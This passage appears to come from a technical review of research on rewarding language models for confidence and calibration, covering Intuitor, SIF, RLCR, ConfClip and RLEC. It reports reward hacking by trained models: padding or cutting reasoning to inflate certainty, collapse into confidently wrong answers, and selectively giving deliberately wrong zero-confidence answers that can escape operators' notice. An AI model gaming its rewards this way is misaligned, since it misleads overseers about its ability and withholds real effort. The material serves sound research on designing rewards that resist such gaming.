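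An alternative is to reward low entropy, meaning predictions concentrated on a few tokens. Repetitive text has very low entropy, because after several repeats the next token is almost certain. When trained with this reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B soon produced the same character whatever the prompt. The 3-billion-parameter model reached about the same peak accuracy as with Intuitor. Its accuracy then declined over two passes through the data as its answers grew longer, while the Intuitor version's accuracy held steady.

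Using the log probability of the whole answer as the reward favours short answers, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens has a log probability of −1.05 and one of 100 tokens has −10.5. With this reward, answer length and accuracy both fell sharply.

Dividing by the number of tokens creates the opposite incentive. The 10-token answer averages −0.105 per token, but adding 90 tokens, each with probability 0.999, raises the average to −0.011. Qwen2.5-1.5B quickly exploited this reward by writing longer answers.

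Self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so predictable padding can raise it. This happened when the researchers computed the score with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers saw no such exploitation when the current model computed the score, and concluded that updating the scorer prevents it. But their main runs lasted only 58 or 117 updates, and the method was already sensitive to its settings. With three times the learning rate they eventually chose, the 7-billion-parameter model's performance rose briefly and then declined.

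### Longer training on code

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four certainty rewards on programming problems: self-certainty, low entropy, the average log probability of the chosen tokens, and the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. The model being trained computed every score with its current weights. In their main experiments, they used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of reasoning and trained it on 6,753 problems without a KL penalty.

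| Measure | Early in training | Certainty rewards, step 100 | Correctness reward, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6 to 36.2 | 24.5 |

When self-certainty was the reward, the model became more certain largely by leaving out its reasoning. Reasoning contains many points where several continuations are plausible, which lowers average certainty, so a model can increase its reward by reasoning less. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 15.2% around step 50 and fell to 9.3% by step 200. With correctness as the reward, accuracy was 15.4% at step 100.

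Collapse can make answers longer as well as shorter. In longer runs with the other three rewards, the model eventually wrote answers close to the 8,192-token limit, with almost no entropy. A KL penalty generally slowed the collapse without stopping it.

For a confidence gate, the most important result is that certainty separated right programs from wrong ones less well after self-certainty training than after training on correctness. Self-certainty training raised certainty for right and wrong programs alike and narrowed the gap between them. A gate with a fixed threshold would have accepted more answers and sorted them less accurately. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reports the opposite for mathematics, where self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones best in the model trained with Intuitor. The tasks and models differed, and Jin and colleagues also trained for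 longer. Each study measured the separation at only one point in training, so it may improve early and deteriorate later.

Qwen3-4B was the one clear exception to the poor results on code. It solved 41.5% of one LiveCodeBench set after training on self-certainty, compared with 34.6% after training on correctness, although the two rewards were nearly equal on a newer set. Jin and colleagues suggest that certainty rewards work once a model is capable enough. Size alone can't explain the exception, because a 7-billion-parameter coding model did worse with every certainty reward than with the correctness reward. For that model and the 1.5-billion-parameter one, a random reward did about as well on code as the certainty rewards.

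### From 73% to zero on MATH

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with Intuitor and a KL penalty. Between steps 30 and 80, the model's average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while its accuracy on separate MATH problems fell from 73.43% to zero. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also fell to zero as its self-certainty rose. In another comparison in the same paper, accuracy under Intuitor fell only from 69.7% to 62.7%.

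In one problem, the model had to add up the proper divisors of 284, meaning all its divisors except 284 itself, and then add up the proper divisors of that sum. The first sum is 1 + 2 + 4 + 71 + 142 = 220, and the proper divisors of 220 add up to 284, which is the answer. The model solved this at its best point in training. By the end of training, it calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 off its list, so it got 78 for the first sum. It then checked the incomplete list repeatedly without finding the error. Its self-certainty was 101.60, up from 93.74 for the earlier, correct answer. The score may have risen partly because repeated checks are easy to predict.

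Lu and colleagues use a simplified model to explain how accuracy can rise and then fall, and they prove that this happens in it. Suppose a model can give three answers: a common wrong one with low certainty, a right one with medium certainty, and a rare wrong one with high certainty. Their certainty scores are 0, 1 and 2. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{u\theta}$, where $u$ is its score and $\theta$ measures how far training has gone, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

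| Training, $\theta$ | Unsure and wrong | Right | Surest and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 2.19 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 11% | 88% |

At first, the right answer gains because it is surer than the common wrong one. Later, the rare wrong answer overtakes it. More generally, the rate of change in accuracy is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}P(\text{right}) = P(\text{right})\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{right}] - \mathbb{E}[u]\bigr),$$

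so accuracy rises only while the model's right answers are surer than its average answer. Real training changes the certainty scores as well as the probabilities, but the example shows that early success doesn't make it safe to continue.

Lu and colleagues' remedy, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), still rewards certainty, but a few extremely certain passages can't earn the reward by themselves. SIF excludes answers shorter than 550 tokens. For each remaining answer, it sorts the tokens from most to least certain and averages their certainty in ten windows of 100 tokens, spread along the sorted list. One answer beats another if it is more certain in at least eight windows. With eight answers to a problem, an answer earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible answers, and 0 otherwise. SIF skips a problem when all the rewards are equal.

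| Average accuracy on 12 tests | Intuitor, best checkpoint | SIF, final checkpoint | Correctness reward, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

The comparison favours Intuitor because choosing the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) requires graded answers. Simpler changes to Intuitor did not prevent collapse in single runs with Qwen3-1.7B. When only the two highest-confidence answers out of eight were rewarded, accuracy peaked at 75.9% and ended at 6.1%. When 10% to 40% of the answers were randomly discarded, final accuracy was between 0% and 15%.

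SIF may delay the collapse without removing its cause. Its accuracy on the training problems fell from 75.2% midway through a 115-step run to 71.1% at the end. A wrong answer that is certain throughout can still win every comparison.

### Collapse as a coupling between problems

The number of training problems also matters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) reports that language-model experiments in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) were stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Ding attributes this to the problems sharing parameters, so that a small common bias can spread to all of them.

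Ding's mathematical model uses sample agreement as the reward instead of self-certainty. It has $N$ yes-or-no problems. The learner answers each one three times and rewards the answers that match the majority. Let $p_i$ be the probability of answering "yes" to problem $i$, and let $z_i = \log[p_i/(1-p_i)]$. Then

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, $v$ affects every problem, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the coupling. In a language model, $v$ could represent a general preference for short answers or for a particular number.

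Rewarding the majority pushes each problem towards its current favourite answer, with an average force of $F(z_i) = p_i(1-p_i)(2p_i-1)$. With learning rate $\eta$ and an average force $\bar F$ over all the problems, this gives

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\bar F.$$

The first term shrinks as $N$ grows because each problem gets a smaller share of the training, but the second term doesn't shrink, because every problem contributes to the shared parameter.

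If half the problems favour "yes" and half favour "no", the average force is zero. Random sampling will still produce a slight shift towards one side, say "yes". While the problems are undecided, with $p_i$ between about 0.21 and 0.79, the shift strengthens the force on the "yes" side and weakens it on the "no" side, so it grows. Once the problems are more decided than that, the shift shrinks. Collapse therefore depends on whether the shared bias becomes large enough before the individual problems settle. The threshold number of problems is approximately

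$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^\star/F(a)]},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial random shift, $a$ is the initial distance of each $z_i$ from zero, and $F^\star \approx 0.096$ is the greatest possible force.

Ding's simulations of this model support the formula. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the threshold rose from 189 problems to 8,740 as the initial probability of the most likely answer to each problem rose from 54% to 75%. No run collapsed when this probability started above 79%. In the runs that collapsed, the model gave every problem the same answer, and accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the reward approached its maximum.

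A confident start protects the simulated learner from collapse but does not correct its errors. The learner's most probable answer was initially right for 80% of the problems. Below the threshold, accuracy stayed near 80%, so the learner became certain of its wrong answers on the rest.

Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to judge whether three digits had a larger sum than three others. A version designed to have no shared bias never collapsed. Adding the bias back made collapse more likely, and with a strong bias almost every run collapsed. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory did not reliably predict collapse. Forecasts based on the initial network were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. For one confident network, the theory predicted almost no growth of the shared bias, yet 17 of 42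 runs collapsed.

Ding did not test a pretrained language model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* shows that the size of the training set matters for language models, but it doesn't establish why. Jin and colleagues also saw a slower decline with certainty rewards when they trained on 279 problems instead of 6,753, though the problems differed too. The coupling could plausibly operate under certainty rewards as well, since cutting the reasoning can raise certainty on many problems at once.

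### Letting an outside check set the sign

Confidence can also adjust a correctness reward without replacing it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CONFCLIP*, use an outside check to decide whether the reward is positive or negative, and confidence to decide its size. The confidence score is the probability of the whole response, adjusted for length:

$$s_i = \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)^{1/|y_i|},$$

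where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes response $y_i$ to question $x$, and $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens. A right answer earns $s_i$ and a wrong one earns $-s_i$, so the most confident mistakes receive the largest penalty. Under Intuitor, the same mistakes would receive the largest reward.

The method, ConfClip, also limits the size of the reward to between 0.8 and 1. Suppose a model gives one right answer with a confidence of 0.5, six wrong answers at 0.9 and one wrong answer at 0.1. Without the limit, the rewards are 0.5, −0.9 and −0.1. Their average is −0.625, so the low-confidence wrong answer has an advantage of 1.05 and training makes it more likely. With the limit, its reward is −0.8 and its advantage is −0.22. In a run without the limit, the model soon gave only wrong answers, with extremely low confidence.

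On MATH, Qwen2.5-3B reached 64.3% accuracy with ConfClip and 63.1% with the ordinary correctness reward. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 72.4% and 71.5%. Answers also became shorter late in training, but here accuracy was higher than with the ordinary reward.

These gains are modest, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure calibration. The reward also doesn't encourage accurate confidence. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $ps - (1-p)s = (2p-1)s$, so even an answer with a 55% chance of being right has the highest expected reward at maximum confidence.

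### When confidence can improve a model

Rewarding confidence can bring out an ability that a model already has if the model sometimes gives the right answer and assigns it more confidence than its other answers. This can help a model that can solve a problem but often strays from it or answers in the wrong format. It helps little when the model lacks the ability or can't follow the basic format. For example, a Llama base model with 3 billion parameters stayed near zero on MATH when trained with Intuitor, probably because it couldn't follow the chat format.

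Since the benefit comes early, confidence might serve as a warm-up before training on correctness. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, a model trained for one pass with Intuitor and then one with the correctness reward scored 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with the correctness reward. Jin and colleagues found no such gain on code. Switching to correctness after 50 steps of self-certainty training gave 15.1%, about the same as using correctness from the start. Switching after 105 steps gave only 12.0%, so 40 steps of training on correctness were not enough to recover the lost accuracy.

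When a model is more confident in a wrong answer than in the right one, rewarding confidence reinforces the mistake. If a model gives seven wrong answers with a self-certainty of 26 and one right answer with 22, the right answer has an advantage of −2.65 and each wrong one has +0.38. Training on that problem makes the right answer rarer. Training on other problems might help, since problems share parameters, but nothing in the reward indicates that the model's favoured answer is wrong. If the model stops producing the right answer altogether, switching to a correctness reward may come too late, because that reward can only reinforce right answers that the model still produces.

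## Can a reward make honest confidence the best policy?

A reward can make honest confidence the best policy if it gives enough credit for right answers and scores the stated confidence with a suitable proper scoring rule. In experiments with small models, such rewards have greatly reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy. They don't guarantee that training will find the honest policy, because a model learns only from the confidence values it tries.

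### Why honesty gives the best Brier score

Suppose a model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $q$. The Brier penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q = p$. Stating the true probability therefore gives the lowest expected penalty, which proves that the Brier score is proper. If $p$ is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

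Some reasonable-looking penalties don't make honest confidence the best policy. Suppose a model has probability $p$ of being right and reports confidence $q$. If the penalty were the distance between confidence and outcome, its expected value would be $p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + (1-2p)q$, which falls as $q$ rises whenever $p$ is above one half. A model with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.42 if it reported 70% confidence and 0.30 if it claimed certainty.

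The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. Its penalty is $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Unlike the Brier penalty, which never exceeds 1, the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so it is harder to combine safely with a reward for correctness.

### Adding the Brier score to a correctness reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model states a confidence $q$ with each answer and earns

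$$R = z - (q - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one −0.01.

An honest model earns $p$ on average from the first term and loses $p(1-p)$ through the second, which leaves $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, with honest reporting, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, while one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

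The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both needed paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. It wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and then its confidence. Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) without a KL penalty.

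The baseline for RLCR was a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and then asked for its confidence. Three other methods were meant to give better confidence scores for the RLVR model's answers. They used the token probability of the answer, a linear probe, and a classifier, which was a second 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to predict whether an answer was right.

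The table shows results on HotpotQA questions with both needed paragraphs present. It also shows averages over six datasets that the model had not trained on, ranging from trivia and school mathematics to graduate-level science.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, new datasets | AUROC, new datasets | ECE, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
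| RLVR, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLVR, probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| RLVR, classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Compared with RLVR, RLCR lost less than a percentage point of accuracy on HotpotQA and cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.03. The RLVR model's stated confidence was useless to a gate because it was almost always above 90% and was no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

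Token probability had a high ECE on HotpotQA but ranked the answers slightly better than RLCR did. An operator could recalibrate it with some graded answers and get a good signal for that task. RLCR's advantage was clearer on the new datasets, where its AUROC hardly fell. But its ECE there was still high, at 0.21, so an operator couldn't safely reuse a threshold chosen on HotpotQA.

RLCR compared less favourably when trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. It again matched RLVR's accuracy on mathematics (72.7% against 72.9%) and reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. But the separate classifier also had an ECE of 0.10 and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. On datasets from other fields, RLCR was slightly less accurate than RLVR (50.9% against 52.5%), but its ECE was 0.25, compared with 0.49 for RLVR and 0.33 for the classifier.

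Most of the improvement came from the reward, and only a small part from the written analysis. When the researchers asked the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty in the same way, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its responses shortened from 249 tokens to 113.

The size of the gain depended on the model. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with RLVR, while Qwen3-8B had 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with RLVR. Both models had an AUROC of 0.58 with RLCR, so their confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly on the task they had trained on.

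Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidence was consistent across different answers to the same question. If only one answer can be right, the confidences in the answers should add up to no more than 100%. The RLCR model's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. On new datasets they often exceeded 100%, although by less than the RLVR model's did.

### How a model can game a proper score

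A proper scoring rule gives a model the highest expected reward for reporting honest confidence in a given answer, but it doesn't make the model choose a good answer. If the Brier score is the only reward, an honest model's average reward is $-p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that its answer is right. The maximum is zero, reached when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model that can't always be right can therefore still get the maximum reward easily, by always giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence.

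Damani and colleagues saw this happen when they continued training a model with the Brier reward alone, after it had already been trained on correctness. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy and ECE were both zero, so it was perfectly calibrated but never correct. A confidence gate would have withheld every answer.

Adding a reward for right answers prevents this only if that reward is large enough. If the Brier penalty has weight $k$, an honest model earns

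$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

on average. This is $p^2$ for weight 1 and $p(2p-1)$ for weight 2. With the logarithmic score at weight 1, it is $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. The table gives the expected reward for honest reporting in each case. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence always earns 0.

| Chance of being right | Brier, weight 1 | Brier, weight 2 | Logarithmic, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
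| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

If a model is trained with weight 2 and its best answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving that answer with 30% confidence has an expected reward of −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores better. The same is true whenever the best answer's chance of being right is below 50%, or below about 65% under the logarithmic reward. With weight 1, an honest attempt always has a higher expected reward than a deliberately wrong answer.

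Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic reward on an artificial task. The model received up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also answer −1, which was never right. With the logarithmic reward, it learned to answer −1 with zero confidence almost every time. With the Brier reward at weight 1, it made real predictions, got 34.4% right and had an ECE of 0.02.

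Training on HotpotQA with the logarithmic reward did not cause a collapse. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR, and ECE was 0.07. The test questions behind these figures all included both paragraphs needed to answer them, so a model that had learned to give up only on harder questions could have gone largely undetected.

### Three conditions that rule out gaming

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this behaviour confidence reward hacking and gives three conditions for a reward that is safe from it. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one.

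- **Interpretability:** $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls.
- **Proper scoring:** the expected reward $p f(q) + (1-p) g(q)$ is highest when $q = p$.
- **Best effort:** the expected reward of an honest model, $p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$, rises with $p$.

Tan and colleagues prove that proper scoring implies interpretability, so in practice a designer has to check only proper scoring and the best-effort condition. The best-effort condition fails when the Brier penalty is too heavy.

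There is a simple test for it. When $p$ increases slightly, an honest model's expected reward changes at the rate

$$f(p) - g(p) + \bigl[p f'(p) + (1-p) g'(p)\bigr] = f(p) - g(p).$$

The bracket is zero because a proper scoring rule makes $q = p$ the best report. Since $f$ rises and $g$ falls, $f - g$ is smallest at zero confidence, so it is enough to check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is almost zero. With the Brier penalty at weight 1, both earn 0, so the reward just passes. At weight 2 it fails, because the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one earns 0. The logarithmic score also fails, because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero.

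A reward for correctness alone meets only a weak version of the conditions. It gives the model no reason to answer wrongly, but the model earns the same reward whatever confidence it states, so it has no incentive to report its confidence honestly.

### The link to abstention penalties

The conditions also connect confidence rewards to a simpler idea, penalising wrong answers so that an unsure model does better to abstain than to guess. Kalai and colleagues proposed giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a confidence threshold. Answering then earns

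$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9.

Now suppose the model states a confidence $q$ without knowing the threshold, and a gate submits its answer at every threshold below $q$. If threshold $t$ has weight $w(t)$, the total rewards are

$$f(q) = \int_0^q w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(q) = -\int_0^q w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

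Choosing $w(t) = 2(1-t)$ gives $f(q) = 1-(1-q)^2$ and $g(q) = -q^2$, which is the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model as if it faced a gate whose threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 1, with more weight on lower thresholds. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting the weak conditions has this form, apart from a fixed amount added for right answers and another, no larger, added for wrong ones.

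Training with a single threshold teaches a model less about its confidence than RLCR does. Damani and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. To maximise that reward, a model only needs to know whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%. The researchers then told the model never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA was the same as with RLCR, but ECE was 0.31 instead of 0.03, and AUROC was 0.61 instead of 0.69.

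### What happened under hackable rewards

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards on a version of HotpotQA that also had paragraphs missing. They sorted the test questions by difficulty, and the table gives the share answered correctly in each group.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 1 | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 |
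| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score, weight 1 | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 |

The results closely match the theory. With weight 1, accuracy was nearly the same as when only correctness was rewarded. With weight 2, it fell by 16% on the easy questions and by 54% on the hard ones, which suggests that the model gave up mainly on questions it was unlikely to get right. The logarithmic reward, which makes giving up worthwhile on more questions, reduced accuracy more at every level. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

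An operator could easily miss this selective hacking. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence improves measured calibration, and Tan and colleagues point out that overall accuracy may still rise during training as the model gets better at other questions. Comparing the model's accuracy at each difficulty level with that of a model trained only on correctness would reveal the problem.

A reward that can be hacked doesn't always lead to hacking. On BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, the Brier reward with weight 2 left accuracy on the hard questions almost unchanged (0.319 against 0.323), even though average accuracy this low should favor giving up. On the harder DeepMath-103K, accuracy under the same reward fell to practically zero at every level. Tan and colleagues leave explaining the difference to future work.

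Part of the explanation may be that average accuracy hides how much a model's chance of success varies between questions. If a model always solves a third of the hard problems and never solves the rest, giving up on the unsolvable ones doesn't lower its accuracy. Training also can't reinforce pairing a wrong answer with low confidence until the model tries it.

The logarithmic score becomes safe if its weight is small enough that a right answer never earns a negative reward, even at the lowest confidence a model can state. In these experiments that confidence was about 0.5%, and a weight of about 0.19 meant that a right answer there earned zero instead of a large negative amount. Accuracy on the hard HotpotQA questions was then 0.209, almost the same as when only correctness was rewarded.

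Meeting the three conditions didn't always protect accuracy. One reward in the study meets all three, giving $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. On the easy DeepMath questions, training with this reward led to an accuracy of 0.331, compared with 0.531 when only correctness was rewarded. The theory shows which policy gets the highest average reward, but not how quickly training will find it. Under this reward, an honest model with a 30% chance of being right gets an average of just 0.05, so a weak incentive to improve on difficult questions may have contributed to the lower accuracy.

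### Choosing which way a model errs

Rewards with the same best policy can still lead to different mistakes, because they differ in how much a model loses by departing from that policy. Under the Brier score, a model that states $q$ when the true chance is $p$ loses $(q-p)^2$ on average compared with stating $p$. The loss is therefore 0.04 whether the model is 20 percentage points too confident or 20 points too cautious.

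The reward that gives $q + \ln(1-q)$ for wrong answers penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If the true chance of being correct is 70%, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. A model that is unsure of its own chances therefore does better to guess low. Tan and colleagues also built rewards that penalize underconfidence more, and ranked all the rewards from most lenient towards overconfidence to most severe. Across three small models and several datasets, the models' confidence errors mostly followed this order, and rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence.

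For a gate in front of a costly or dangerous action, a reward that favours caution could make sense. But the gate would also withhold more correct answers, and the drop on DeepMath is a reason to check the reward's effect on accuracy first.

The model learns to state the chance that the correctness check will accept its answer, which may differ from the chance that the answer is true. If the check wrongly rejects one right answer in ten, a model that is always right gets the most reward by stating 90% confidence. Damani and colleagues found that errors in checking math answers could make training unstable, so they used only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly.

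### Why a model may rarely try low confidence

Even a perfect reward can't teach a model much about confidence values it almost never states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question from three models with up to 8 billion parameters, before any confidence training. In each model, fewer than 5% of answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones.

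Reinforcement learning compares the values that a model happens to sample, so rare values get little attention. Suppose the model chooses among confidence values $q_i$ with probabilities $\pi_i$, and let $u_i$ be the expected reward for stating $q_i$. If $\eta_i$ is the model's raw score for that value and $J$ is its average reward, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

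The push towards a value is thus proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose the true chance of being right is 30%, and the model states 95% in 98% of its samples and 30% in the other 2%. The average Brier penalty is 0.63 for stating 95% and 0.21 for stating 30%, so the honest value is much better. Yet the push towards it is only 0.008. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.106, about 13 times as strong. With eight samples per question, there is an 85% chance that none of them states the honest value.

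When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell during training but AUROC didn't improve. The model also continued to give few different confidence values per question. A model that gives the same high confidence on every question can reduce its ECE by lowering that value slightly, which brings average confidence closer to average accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones.

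The test results are more favourable to RLCR than this training curve. On eight mathematics tests, AUROC was 0.82 after RLCR, compared with 0.72 before training and 0.73 after RLVR. So the stated confidence became better at ranking answers, but it still responded too little to difficulty. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

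Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use the whole scale. The original model answers each question 50 times. If it gets a share $s$ right, the target confidence for an answer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}z,$$

where $z$ is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a question the model solves 40% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 70% and a wrong one 20%. These average out to 40%, so the targets match the model's success rate on the question while still marking down its errors.

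Most questions are either easy or hopeless for a model, and 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. Training therefore used equal numbers of answers for each target value. The model learned confidence from all of these answers but reasoning only from the correct ones, so it was not trained to repeat its mistakes.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, other fields | ECE, other fields |
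|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| RLCR only | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

Fine-tuning alone lowered ECE in other fields but made the ranking there worse than before training. Reinforcement learning improved the ranking, and it worked better from the wider range of starting values. Average accuracy was slightly higher than with RLCR alone, at 67.2% versus 65.3% in mathematics and 45.7% versus 44.0% elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found improvements in average AUROC and ECE with all five confidence-training methods they tried.

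Damani and colleagues gave their mathematics model supervised training on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis before RLCR. This improved how well its confidence ranked its answers in mathematics, raising AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy in other fields fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often reasoned its way to the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line warning in the prompt brought accuracy back up to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a formatting habit, not from lost knowledge.

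### Letting the user set the target

RLCR trains a model to state its confidence as a number, and a gate is then used to decide whether to give the answer. An alternative is to tell the model how reliable its answers must be and let it decide whether to answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trains single models to do this with a method called RLEC. The user writes a target $t$ in the prompt. If $t$ is 0.8, the model should answer or abstain so that at least 80% of the answers it gives are right.

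The obvious reward is the abstention penalty, with $t$ varying from question to question. Wu and colleagues had already tried this, but their model made about the same number of errors at every target. He and colleagues traced the failure to GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation.

Suppose four of eight responses to a question are wrong and four are abstentions, which earn 0. Each error earns −1 at a target of 50% and −9 at a target of 90%. Subtracting the mean reward gives the errors advantages of −0.5 and −4.5, respectively. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both into −1, so the model gets the same training signal for a mild penalty as for a severe one. Most groups in training contained only one or two different rewards, so little information about the target survived the division. Leaving out the division preserves that information, and Damani and colleagues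 and Tan and colleagues also left it out in their experiments.

The penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, so questions with high targets can dominate the training. To limit this, RLEC multiplies all three rewards by $(1-t)^b$. This factor is positive and the same for every response to a question, so the best decision is still to answer when $p$ is above $t$. With $b = 0$ and a target of 90%, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −9. With $b = 1$, they earn 0.1 and −0.9. Training starts at $b = 0$, which gives a strong signal for telling targets apart, and gradually moves to $b = 1$, which is more stable. When $b$ was kept at 1 throughout, the model failed to distinguish the targets.

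Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters were trained on 30,000 examples from mathematics and HotpotQA, then tested on eight datasets. As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%. The average accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, which was still 9 points below the highest target.

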